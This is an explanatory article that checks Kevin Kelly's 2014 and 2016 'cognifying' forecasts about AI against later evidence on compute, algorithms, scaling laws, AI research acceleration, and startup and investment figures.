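# Kevin Kelly's "cognifying" forecasts: what he predicted about AI in 2014 and 2016, and what came true

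## What did Kevin Kelly predict about AI, and when?

"Cognifying" is the American writer Kevin Kelly's word for adding machine intelligence to a thing or process that lacked it, as electrifying once added power. Kelly helped launch the technology magazine *Wired* in 1993 and was its executive editor until January 1999. In an essay for the magazine in October 2014, and again in his 2016 book *The Inevitable*, he argued that artificial intelligence (AI) had begun to work after decades of disappointment and would now spread through the economy as a cheap, dull utility. He made a handful of forecasts tied to that argument, including two for specific dates that have now arrived.

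Kelly already had a reputation for such predictions. When the literary agent John Brockman introduced Kelly's *The Technium* (2014) on Edge, Brockman's online salon for scientists and writers, he quoted David Carr of the New York Times, who had described Kelly's pronouncements as "often both grandiose and correct."

### 2009: a mind on the web

For its 2009 annual question, Edge asked contributors what would change everything. Kelly (2009), in *A New Kind of Mind*, answered that a cheap, powerful and ubiquitous AI would. The essay already contains much of his later argument. Kelly wrote that adding a very small amount of intelligence to an existing process would lift it to another level, and that people could add it "wherever we now apply electricity." He expected them to waste it, as they had wasted earlier kinds of power. He thought this wasteful use, in vending machines, shoes, tax returns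 and pulse meters, would be more disruptive than grand projects like curing cancer. The intelligence did not have to be superhuman, or even humanlike. Adapting the computer scientist Alan Kay's quip that perspective is worth 80 IQ points, he wrote that ubiquity is worth 80 IQ points for an AI.

In his 2009 answer, Kelly also described increasing returns, with Google's rise in mind. The more people use the web, the more it learns, which in turn leads more people to use it. He concluded that the first genuine AI would probably emerge from the web as a whole, a "superorganism of a billion CPUs" trained by everyone who clicked on a link or made one, rather than from a single supercomputer in a laboratory. He thought a machine cut off from the web would be at a disadvantage, and that ideally the intelligence would be free, like the web's commons.

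That last hope had faded by 2014. Kelly still predicted the feedback loop, but he now expected it to belong to companies, and a few of them to sell what he had once imagined as a commons.

### 2014: electricity and Amazon Web Services

*Wired* published Kelly's essay "The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World" on 27 October 2014, according to History of Information's *Three Breakthroughs that Finally Unleased AI on the World*. Kelly argued that AI had taken off when it did because of cheap parallel computation, big data and better algorithms. He based his picture of what would come next on two analogies.

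The older comparison is to electricity. "Everything that we formerly electrified we will now cognitize," Kelly wrote, using an earlier form of the word that became "cognify". Electricity has no purpose of its own, so its history is about the things people added it to. If AI is like that, most of the money and novelty come from adding it to other things. This reasoning led Kelly to his best-known line, that the business plans of the next 10,000 startups were easy to forecast: "Take X and add AI."

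The second analogy is Amazon Web Services, the part of Amazon that rents out computing power and storage over the internet. A startup that uses it owns no data centre and pays for what it consumes. According to notes on *The Inevitable* at sive.rs, the site of the entrepreneur Derek Sivers, the AI on the horizon looked like Amazon's service, "cheap, reliable, industrial-grade digital smartness running behind everything". According to the essay, customers would take "as much IQ as you want but no more than you need." The cloud analogy is clearer than the electricity one about who does the work. A few large suppliers build and run the AI remotely, and everybody else rents it.

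Kelly contrasted this picture with two others that were common at the time. One was HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the other was what he called "a Singularitan rapture of superintelligence", the idea that self-improving machines will soon surpass human understanding. He expected AI to be a "supremely boring" utility that people would notice mainly when it failed. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2014), a former IBM executive who quoted the essay at length on his blog that November, placed Kelly and himself "firmly in the AI-as-a-tool camp".

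Kelly compared AI to electricity, but he thought that an AI service, unlike electricity, gets better as more people use it, because users supply the data from which it learns. In his view, a company that benefits from this cycle grows too big and too fast for newcomers to catch. He therefore expected AI to come from "an oligarchy of two or three large, general-purpose cloud-based commercial intelligences".

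In the same essay, Kelly predicted that within ten years, 99 percent of the AI that people interacted with, directly or indirectly, would consist of "supersmart specialists", each very good at one thing and capable of little else. His examples were a car that drives and a medical system that diagnoses. This prediction is compatible with the preceding one if the general-purpose AI stays with the supplier, out of sight, and customers use only narrow products made from it.

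Kelly did not want AI to be conscious. He wanted a self-driving car to watch the road, not brood over an argument with the garage, and a hospital's AI never to wonder whether it should have majored in English. He thought engineers might have to find ways to prevent consciousness, and that sellers would probably advertise their most expensive AI services as "consciousness-free".

Kelly based his model of how people would work with AI on chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted matches in which each side was a human with a computer. In such a pair, called a centaur, the human considers the computer's suggestions and sometimes overrules them. Intagrand, a team of several people and several programs, won a 2014 tournament for mixed teams, and Kelly called it the best chess player of the day. He also pointed out that unaided human players had improved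 since Deep Blue, and that the number of grandmasters had more than doubled. He reasoned that if AI made better chess players, it could also make better pilots, doctors, judges and teachers. Much of the essay's optimism about work rests on this argument from a single game, which has fixed rules and an undisputed winner.

### 2016: what the book changed

In the chapter "Cognifying", Kelly combined the 2014 essay with an older one about robots. *Better Than Human* (Kelly, 2012) argued that 70 percent of American workers lived on farms two centuries earlier, and that automation had since removed all but 1 percent of their jobs. Kelly forecast that automation would likewise replace 70 percent of today's occupations before the end of the century. The book repeats this figure and adds a comic seven-stage sequence in which a worker insists that no robot could do the job, gives it up, then finds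 a better job and insists that no robot could do that one either. Kelly expected the people who worked best with machines to succeed.

Kelly reused most of the essay's language in the book and gave startups the same advice. Elsewhere in the book, he imagined the greybeards of 2050 envying the innovators of 2016, who could pick almost any category, add some AI and put it on the cloud. In the essay, he wrote that extra IQ could make almost anything "new, different, or interesting". In the book, he changed "interesting" to "more valuable", which sounds more commercial.

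Two numbers also seem to have changed between the essay and the book. Quotewise, a collection of quotations, has Kelly forecasting that by 2026 Google's main product would be AI, not search, but it names no source. The year in the essay appears to have been 2024. If so, Kelly moved the deadline with the publication date, keeping it about ten years away. He also expected private investment in AI to keep growing at its recent pace. In Think Insights' summary of the book, that pace is 70 percent a year over four years; in the essay, it appears to have been 62 percent.

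Some lines that circulate as Kelly's come from people he quoted. The sive.rs notes mix two of them with Kelly's own sentences. One compares AI to a rocket, with algorithms as the engine and data as the fuel. It comes from the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng, as is clear in Kelly's *Wired Magazine Co-Founder Talks Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthroughs* (2016), an excerpt from the chapter published by StartupNation. The other is a forecast that a child born today will rarely need a doctor for a diagnosis as an adult. The physician Alan Greene made that forecast, so it should not be counted among Kelly's.

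### The forecasts that can be checked

Kelly seldom said how to score his forecasts, so the last column below is an interpretation that stays as close to his wording as possible. The table omits the automation forecast because it runs to 2100.

| Forecast | Date | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| The next 10,000 startups will "take X and add AI" | None given | New companies in many industries, at least 10,000 of them, build their business on adding AI to an existing product or task |
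| Private investment in AI keeps growing at its recent rate | None given | Growth of roughly 62 percent a year (essay) or 70 percent (book), sustained over several years |
| Google's main product will be AI, not search | 2024 in the essay, 2026 in the book | AI outranks search in what Google sells, or at least in what people chiefly use it for |
| Two or three suppliers will dominate | None given | Two or three firms hold most of the market for general-purpose AI delivered over the cloud, and newcomers cannot break in |
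| 99 percent of the AI people interact with will be specialists | October 2024, or 2026 counting from the book | Almost all the AI an ordinary person meets, directly or behind the scenes, does one kind of task |
| Premium AI services will be advertised as "consciousness-free" | None given | Sellers present the absence of consciousness as a selling point |
| Centaurs will outperform, in chess and beyond it | None given | Human-AI teams beat both humans alone and AI alone, and professionals get better at their work by using AI |

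The Google forecast is much easier to meet if "main product" means the one people use most, since Google could put AI inside search, than if it means the one that earns the most revenue, which is advertising. The specialist forecast is also loosely worded, because "directly or indirectly" covers every spam filter and recommendation engine a person never notices.

### What "inevitable" means

The book's title implies more certainty than Kelly claimed. In his 2016 TED talk, *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*, Kelly said that technological systems have leanings because the physics and chemistry of wires, switches and electrons produce the same patterns again and again. He compared these leanings to gravity. Rain that falls on a valley will run downhill, but nobody can predict the path of a single drop. In the same way, he said, the telephone and the internet were inevitable,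 but the iPhone and Twitter were not.

Kelly's method is to predict the general direction of change rather than specific outcomes. Financial Sense's *The Future According to Kevin Kelly*, a friendly review, praised the book for writing about forces such as cognifying and tracking, whereas other futurists describe flying cars. The method is sensible, but it makes his broad claim very hard to prove wrong, because "AI will spread into more things" has no deadline and names no product. The claims in the table could be proved wrong, because there he departed from his method and predicted specifics such as a particular company, a number of suppliers, and a percentage.

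Kelly also has a more modest account of forecasting. On 21 September 2026, in *Predicting the Present* (Kelly, 2026), he reissued a set of quotations from *Wired*'s first five years and remarked that "all predictions of the future are really just predictions of the present." The same sentence appears in Edge's *Predicting the Present, First Five Years of Wired* (2010), four years before the AI essay, so it did not originate as a retreat after people could check his AI forecasts. In 2026 he added that the forecasts that lasted were those that had described their own time most accurately.

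The collection supports him fairly well. In 1993 Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of MIT's Media Lab, predicted that more than one in ten travellers would be wearing a head-mounted display within five years. A month later the computer designer Danny Hillis said that people would soon know as little about which computer they were using as about where their electricity came from. Hillis was describing where networks were already heading, and Kelly made the same analogy about twenty years later.

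By that rule, Kelly's 2014 forecasts mostly described the AI that people encountered in 2014, which recommended films, tagged friends in photographs or won at chess. He still forecasts this way. On 22 September 2026, the day after the post, he told an audience in China that within five years 99 percent of AI would have no direct contact with people, according to Sina's *凯文·凯利：未来五年，99%的AI可能不会直接面对人类* (2026). Software agents would instead call on, bargain with and trade with each other. He gave the same percentage in 2014 for the share of AI that would be specialised, and now applies it to the technology of 2026.

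### Early readers

David Brooks devoted a New York Times column to the essay within days, and the Indian newspaper Business Standard reprinted the column as *Our machine masters*. Brooks accepted Kelly's argument that increasing returns would lead to an oligarchy, but he disliked that prospect and asked who would restrain it. The ten largest websites' share of American page views had already risen from 31 per cent in 2001 to 75 per cent in 2010. Brooks warned that engineers at a few gigantic companies would gain a large and hidden power to steer other people's choices, and he wrote that anyone who expected them to use it only for good had "not read enough history".

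The robots essay drew a different worry from New Statesman (2013), which warned that displaced workers might not always find new jobs. It quoted the 70 percent forecast just after recalling that factories had once absorbed the workers displaced by threshing machines. Kelly saw the same history as a reason to expect new occupations. In *Planning for the robot revolution* (2013), on her blog mathbabe, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil took his purpose to be making peace with a revolution that he regarded as inevitable, already under way and good. She did like his line that demanding humanlike AI is as mistaken as demanding that aeroplanes flap their wings. Kelly returned to that theme in a later answer to Edge, *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), where he argued that the most important thing about thinking machines is that they will think differently from people.

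Kelly replied to the charge of fatalism that the direction of a technology still leaves a good deal to decide. In the book he advised readers to listen to where technologies lean and to bend "our expectations, regulations, and products" accordingly. He included regulations, so he was not telling governments to stand aside. But he described only how the law should adapt to the technology. That is a weak answer to Brooks's worry about a few firms having too much power, because Kelly himself saw this concentration as one of the directions in which technology leans.

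## Were cheap parallel chips, big data and better algorithms the right explanation?

Kelly picked the right three causes in chips, data and algorithms. He was less reliable on how each one worked, and he left out the result that best supports him, which came from an image-recognition contest in 2012. He also treated the three as separate trends, but the algorithms that have mattered most since then are the ones that make use of more chips and more data.

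### Chips: one graphics card, not a cluster

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by the strength of its connection, adds the products and passes the total through a simple function. Units in the same layer do not depend on each other's results, so a chip with enough cores can calculate them all at once. Ordinary processors of the 2000s had only a few fast cores. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that draws the images in a video game, has hundreds of slower cores that do the same calculation on different numbers.

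Kelly wrote that Andrew Ng and a team at Stanford realised in 2009 that GPUs could run neural networks in parallel. He said that traditional processors needed several weeks for a network with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths), and that Ng found a cluster of GPUs could do the job in a day. Kelly's source, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009), gives the same network size and times, but the team used a single Nvidia GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores and one gigabyte of memory, rather than a cluster.

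The error matters because the team argued that clusters were poorly suited to the job. Training changes the connection strengths slightly after each small batch of examples, and each change builds on the one before. This makes it hard to give separate batches to separate machines and add up the results at the end, whereas a GPU can divide the work within a single change. A later paper, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, also treats clusters and GPUs as two different routes to larger networks. Correcting the error helps Kelly's case for *cheap* computation, because the team needed only a part from a gaming computer.

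The speed-up depended on the network. Raina and colleagues found the card about 13 times faster than a dual-core processor on their smallest fully connected network and 73 times faster on their largest, which had 45 million parameters. Processing a million examples with the largest took 29 minutes instead of about 35 hours. The speed-up was only about tenfold for the sparser design that let them reach 100 million parameters. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers took 20 milliseconds, but the calculation itself was only half a percent of that. The rest was spent moving the numbers on and off the card, so they kept the parameters on the card throughout and sent the examples over in large chunks.

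They also weren't the first to run neural networks on GPUs. They cite a 2006 paper in which Chellapilla, Puri and Simard did so with another kind of network.

### Algorithms: a method the field soon dropped

For algorithms, Kelly credited Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, with a "key tweak" in 2006 that optimised the results from each layer, so that learning built up faster through the stack. This is a loose description of a real method. Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers, adjusting each connection to reduce the error. In networks with many layers, the error signal tended to fade before it reached the early layers.

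Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got round this by training one layer at a time, without any right answers. The first layer turns the raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into a pattern of active and inactive units. The program then runs the layer in reverse to produce a reconstruction of the image. For each connection between a pixel $x_i$ and a unit $h_j$, it compares how often the two are active together in the real data and in the reconstruction, and changes the connection strength $w_{ij}$ in proportion to the difference:

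$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\left(\langle x_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle x_i h_j\rangle_{\text{reconstruction}}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. Once the first layer is good enough, its patterns become the data for the second layer, and so on. Ng's team sped up this method in 2009.

Training one layer at a time helped persuade researchers that deep networks were worth pursuing, but they later largely stopped using it. Better starting values, units that let the error signal through more easily, more labelled examples and faster chips let them train all the layers together by plain backpropagation. The leading image-recognition systems were trained this way by 2014, so the method Kelly named was not producing the results he was writing about.

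Kelly also wrote that the key was to organise networks into stacked layers, but layered networks were much older. Yann LeCun and colleagues used one to read handwritten digits in 1989. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Andrej Karpathy rebuilt that network at the same size in 2022 and cut its error rate by 60 percent by training it with modern techniques. "Better algorithms" is a fair label for that kind of steady improvement.

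### Data, and the contest Kelly left out

A network with millions of parameters can memorise a small set of examples but fail on anything new. With more, and more varied, examples, memorising stops working and learning general patterns becomes the best way to reduce the error. Kelly made the point informally, noting that even a child needs a dozen examples to tell cats from dogs and that machines need far more. His list of data sources included web cookies, search results, Wikipedia and people's records of their own activities.

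The list did not include ImageNet, the dataset that mattered most for image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that people had sorted into categories by hand. In its 2012 contest, programs had to recognise objects from 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each picture. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network with about 60 million parameters, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The correct answer was missing from its five guesses 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry.

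All three of Kelly's causes were present. The examples came from ImageNet, the chips were two gaming GPUs that ran for five or six days, and the algorithm was a descendant of LeCun's 1989 design with several improvements. The team trained all the layers together, without first training them one by one, so Hinton had moved on from his 2006 method two years before Kelly's essay. When Kelly retold the three breakthroughs in his 2016 book, he kept the cluster and the 2006 method and still did not mention the contest.

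A single contest cannot show which cause was holding the others back. Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* that data was the limiting cause. For six well-known advances, he looked up how old the main algorithm and dataset were at the time.

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
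| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's near-human object recognition, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

When the breakthroughs in Wissner-Gross's table came, the algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three. This is good evidence that a published algorithm is not enough, which counts against Kelly's emphasis on 2006. It is weak evidence that data mattered more than chips, because the table omits hardware, and fast hardware was also recent each time. Wissner-Gross chose only successes, so the table leaves out datasets that did not lead to a breakthrough. He also dated each algorithm from its first publication, though the winning systems used later variants.

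He suggested that the algorithms and hardware needed to pass standardised human exams, or even the Turing test, might already exist, and that only the right data was missing. The language models that later passed such exams used far more hardware than anyone had then, and an algorithm nobody had yet published.

### After Kelly: the transformer and scaling laws

That algorithm was the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced in 2017. Earlier language networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary, so the computer cannot process the 500th word until it has finished the 499th. In a transformer, each word draws directly on other words in the passage, and the network calculates how much weight to give each one. During training, the computer can process every word at once, mostly through the big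 multiplications that GPUs do best.

Kelly wrote that to recognise a spoken word, a program must process all its sounds in relation to one another. This description fits the transformer better than it fits most of the language and speech programs of 2014.

His essay also argued that AI would keep improving as long as the three trends continued. He gave no reason to expect any particular rate. Scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, supplied one. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential set in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised it in 2022:

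$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the model's average error when it predicts the next word or piece of a word. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of training text. $E$ is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants. If $\alpha$ is about one third, which is close to the published value, making the model ten times as large roughly halves the error due to its limited size. This error falls predictably, but each further halving requires a model another ten times as large.

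Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ calculations, so more data means more computation even if the model stays the same size. Kaplan's group had advised putting most of any extra computation into larger models. Hoffmann's group found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Ho and colleagues estimate that this correction reduces the computation needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of two to four.

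### How much was computation and how much was algorithms?

Ho and colleagues also tried to measure the shares, using results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given score about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, algorithms would have reduced the computation needed 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Over the same period, the computation developers used for training grew about a millionfold. They attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to scaling up and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

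One of their comparisons roughly separates Kelly's three causes. They compare a 2012 network with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, and attribute about 49 percent of the improvement to a larger model, 32 percent to more data and 19 percent to more efficient algorithms. The 19 percent includes some of the benefit of *better* data, which their method cannot separate out. They also warn that no pair of models in their collection shows a saving close to 22,000-fold.

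In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for that saving by removing modern improvements from small transformers one at a time and measuring how much extra computation each removal required. Most of the changes reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Together, including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

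They found the missing gains when they varied the amount of computation. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about eightfold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, and they estimated it at about 77-fold for the computation typical of 2017. Extrapolating to 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold saving. The transformer and Hoffmann's correction to the balance of model size and data made up 88 percent of that saving on a logarithmic scale. None of their own models had more than 29 million parameters, so they were extrapolating a very long way.

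If they are roughly right, nobody can give algorithms a fixed share of the credit, because the best ones help more when developers have more computation. Ho and colleagues, who mostly treated the transformer as a fixed gain, estimated that gain at only about sevenfold. Either way, Kelly understates the role of computation by giving the three causes equal weight. Cheap chips explain the start of the boom better than what followed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Training costs have climbed 3.5-fold a year, so developers got most of their extra computation by spending more.

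### A hundredfold in ten years

Kelly predicted that Google would have an unrivalled AI after ten more years of better algorithms, with a thousand times more data and 100 times more computing resources. A hundredfold rise in computing over ten years means multiplying it by about 1.6 each year ($1.585^{10} \approx 100$).

According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million. For AI models since 2010, Epoch AI puts the growth at 4.4-fold a year, or about 2.7 million-fold in a decade. Even fourfold annual growth would give about a million-fold increase over ten years.

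These figures measure different things, so they don't show that Kelly was out by a factor of 100,000. He was talking about a whole company's computing resources, while Epoch AI counts the calculations used to train one model. That count can grow much faster than a company's stock of machines if the company devotes more of them to a single model and runs them for longer. A somewhat closer comparison is the total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter, which by Epoch AI's figures has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it would rise about 9,500-fold in ten years. Kelly was too cautious on this measure as well, but he missed more by underestimating how much computation developers would put into single models.

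### Do only the inputs grow exponentially?

Ten years after the essay, Kelly cited the growth of computation as a reason for patience. He wrote *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025) in November 2024 for *Wired*'s Middle East edition and reissued it on his blog, The Technium, the next year because he thought it still held up. "The only exponential in AI is in its input," he argued. He said that modest improvements in reasoning required exponentially more data and computation and that AI was not compounding, so "we have time."

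Scaling laws support part of this, since each equal reduction in error requires multiplying the inputs. So does the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rises in a straight line while training computation multiplies. But the line has become steeper. It rises 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 for other models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, two months before Kelly wrote.

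Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the scale. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the logarithm of that length because it makes the trend roughly straight, so the length itself has grown exponentially. Kelly's "only" was therefore too strong. The same analysis found a speed-up in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Those three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may be smaller in other areas.

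The harder test of "not compounding" is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this. It guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI progress is compounding, because AI is helping to produce better AI.

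The estimate is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and it applies to well-specified tasks. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

Two critics accept that Anthropic sped up but question how much of the speedup came from AI's help. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli points out that researchers need computation for experiments as well as for training the finished model. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computation for their experiments. Once he counts that extra computation, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. This would support part of Kelly's claim, because more of the progress would again come from increased computation.

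The other objection is more damaging to the idea of compounding. In a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, the writer observes that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's came in late 2025. On this reading, each company got the same one-off boost from the same technique at different times.

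If the cause was a one-off boost, Anthropic's progress should settle at the new, faster rate. If the main cause is AI's help with research, the rate should rise again as the models improve. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent that over the next year. Even a one-off boost fits poorly with the "very slow" increase in intelligence on which Kelly based his advice that there was time.

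## Did startups take X and add AI?

Startups did take X and add AI, but most did so years later than a literal reading of Kelly's line requires. He gave no date and named no X. Taken literally, his line meant that most of the next 10,000 startups after October 2014 would be built around AI, which was wrong. A looser reading is that adding AI would become the standard business plan for a new company. That has been true since 2023 at Y Combinator, the best-known startup programme, but AI companies still account for fewer than half of American venture deals.

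### Counting to 10,000

Nobody keeps a register of startups, so people usually count companies that raise venture capital, which is money that investors put into young companies in return for shares. *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the data company PitchBook, reports that 3,939 American companies raised their first venture round in 2015, 3,548 in 2016 and 3,678 in 2017. The 10,000th of these companies therefore raised its first round around September 2017, or sooner if other countries are included. Few of those companies sold AI. Even in 2022, AI companies accounted for only 21 percent of first rounds outside the life sciences.

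A more generous test counts only the startups that added AI and checks when they reached 10,000. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts newly funded AI companies worldwide that have raised more than $1.5 million. It gives 3,499 for 2025, and MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reprints the index's counts for earlier years. The counts from 2015 onward add up to 9,582 by the end of 2022 and 11,473 by the end of 2023. By this test, the total reached Kelly's 10,000 in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

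The table compares those counts with AI's share of American venture capital and of Y Combinator's startups, which it funds in batches several times a year. The venture shares come from yearly totals in *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026), except the last figure for money, which comes from the American venture industry's association (NVCA, 2026). The 2021 to 2024 figures for Y Combinator come from Rocketlist's *The YC Mortality Table* (2026).

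| Year | Newly funded AI companies, worldwide | AI share of US venture deals | AI share of US venture money | AI share of Y Combinator startups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 568 | – | – | under 20% |
| 2015 | 572 | – | – | under 20% |
| 2016 | 712 | 15% | 15% | under 20% |
| 2017 | 983 | 19% | 17% | under 20% |
| 2018 | 1,234 | 22% | 20% | under 20% |
| 2019 | 1,198 | 23% | 25% | under 20% |
| 2020 | 1,406 | 25% | 28% | under 20% |
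| 2021 | 1,876 | 27% | 34% | 20% |
| 2022 | 1,601 | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| 2023 | 1,891 | 32% | 42% | 62% |
| 2024 | 2,049 | 38% | 54% | 79% |
| 2025 | 3,499 | 43% | 65% | 92% (autumn batch) |
| 2026 | – | 43% (to June) | 83% (to September) | – |

The "under 20%" entries come from Palazzolo's *What We Can Learn From AI Startups in Y Combinator's Latest Batch*, which gives that as the usual share before AI startups jumped to more than 60 percent of a batch. The 92 percent figure is from CB Insights, as reported in Crowdfund Insider's *AI Infrastructure Trends and Y Combinator backed Startups Examined in New Report* (2026). There is no usable figure for 2026 yet because only just over half of that year's companies have a subject tag.

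### Before and after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, startups moved in the direction Kelly forecast, but not on the scale he forecast. AI's share of American deals rose by about two percentage points a year from 2016 to 2022, then by about five a year until 2025. At Y Combinator the change was much more sudden. The jump there from 20 to 32 percent in 2022 is weak evidence that the change began before ChatGPT, because Rocketlist uses companies' current tags. It therefore counts a 2022 startup that switched to AI in 2023 as an AI startup from the beginning.

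The pace probably changed partly because adding AI became much easier. A startup in 2016 that wanted AI for an unusual task generally had to collect its own examples and hire specialists to train a model. Kyle Stanford and colleagues point out that founders can now build on a foundation model, a large model that somebody else has trained. Kelly had described this arrangement, with AI rented from the cloud, but he was early because the AI available to rent in 2014 could do so little.

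The startups of 2024 fit Kelly's slogan, "take X and add AI", closely. Sherwood News' *Three-quarters of founders in the latest Y Combinator cohort are working on* lists an AI interior designer, an AI that conducts business interviews, a conversational companion for children, a tool for making hit songs, and a voice that takes orders at drive-throughs. The article offers three explanations for AI's rising share: Y Combinator may prefer such companies, more founders may want to start them, or more founders may describe their product as AI because investors like to hear it.

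AI's share of venture capital grew largely because investors put much less money into other kinds of startup. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, AI companies took 30 percent of the world's venture capital in 2022 and 61 percent in 2025. But they raised almost the same amount in 2025 ($258.7 billion) as in 2021 ($257.3 billion), while venture capital for everything else fell from more than $540 billion to $168 billion.

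Most of the money did not go to companies like the one behind the drive-through voice. AI firms in computing infrastructure and hosting took $109.3 billion of the 2025 total, and the median AI deal was only $5 million. In the United States, AI companies took 86 percent of venture money in the first half of 2026 but made only 43 percent of the deals. The number of deals is a better measure of Kelly's forecast than the amount invested, because a few very large rounds for companies that supply the AI can make up much of the total.

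### The investment forecast

Kelly reported that 322 companies with "AI-like technology" had attracted more than $2 billion in 2013. At the essay's growth rate of 62 percent a year, that becomes, in billions of dollars:

$$2 \times 1.62^{11} \approx 403 \text{ for 2024}, \qquad 2 \times 1.62^{12} \approx 653 \text{ for 2025}$$

The book's rate of 70 percent would give nearly $1.2 trillion for 2025 from the same base.

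Stanford HAI puts actual private investment at $151.5 billion in 2024 and $344.7 billion in 2025, or 38 and 53 percent of what the essay's rate implies. Taken at face value, growth from $2 billion to $344.7 billion averages 54 percent a year, so the essay's rate would be slightly too high but very good for a 12-year extrapolation.

The earlier and later figures both come from the data firm Quid, but they use different definitions. Kelly's source found 322 AI companies that received any investment in 2013, while the current series has 495 for that year, even though it includes only newly funded ones. Some of the apparent growth therefore comes from the wider definition.

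Growth is slower in series that use one definition throughout. The OECD figures rise from $8.3 billion in 2012 to $258.7 billion in 2025, or about 30 percent a year. Stanford HAI's broadest measure, which adds acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings, grew about fortyfold from 2013 to 2025, or 36 percent a year. Investment therefore grew very fast, but at roughly half the 62 percent a year that Kelly expected to continue. At 62 percent, the OECD's $8.3 billion would have reached $4.4 trillion by 2025, ten times all the venture capital invested worldwide that year. Growth was also unsteady, and AI venture capital fell by 52 percent between 2021 and 2023.

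The totals differ even for 2025 alone. *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025* (Çelebi, 2026) reports Crunchbase's figure, which is well below the OECD's and Stanford HAI's. The OECD counts only venture capital, while Stanford HAI includes private equity. Depending on the source, investment that year was between a third and a half of Kelly's $653 billion.

The 2026 boom has not closed the gap. At Kelly's rate, investment would reach almost $1.06 trillion for the year. American AI companies raised about $427 billion in the first nine months, according to NVCA. The United States received 83 percent of the world's private AI investment in 2025, so the rest of the world is unlikely to make up the difference.

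### Was the AI real?

*The State of AI: Divergence*, a 2019 report by the London investment firm MMC Ventures, reviewed 2,830 European companies classified as AI startups. It found evidence that AI was important to the product in only about 60 percent of them. Outside databases had often given the other 40 percent the label, so the many news stories that reported this as fraud were unfair to some of those companies. Still, the companies had little reason to correct the label, because AI startups attracted 15 to 50 percent more funding than other software companies, according to MMC.

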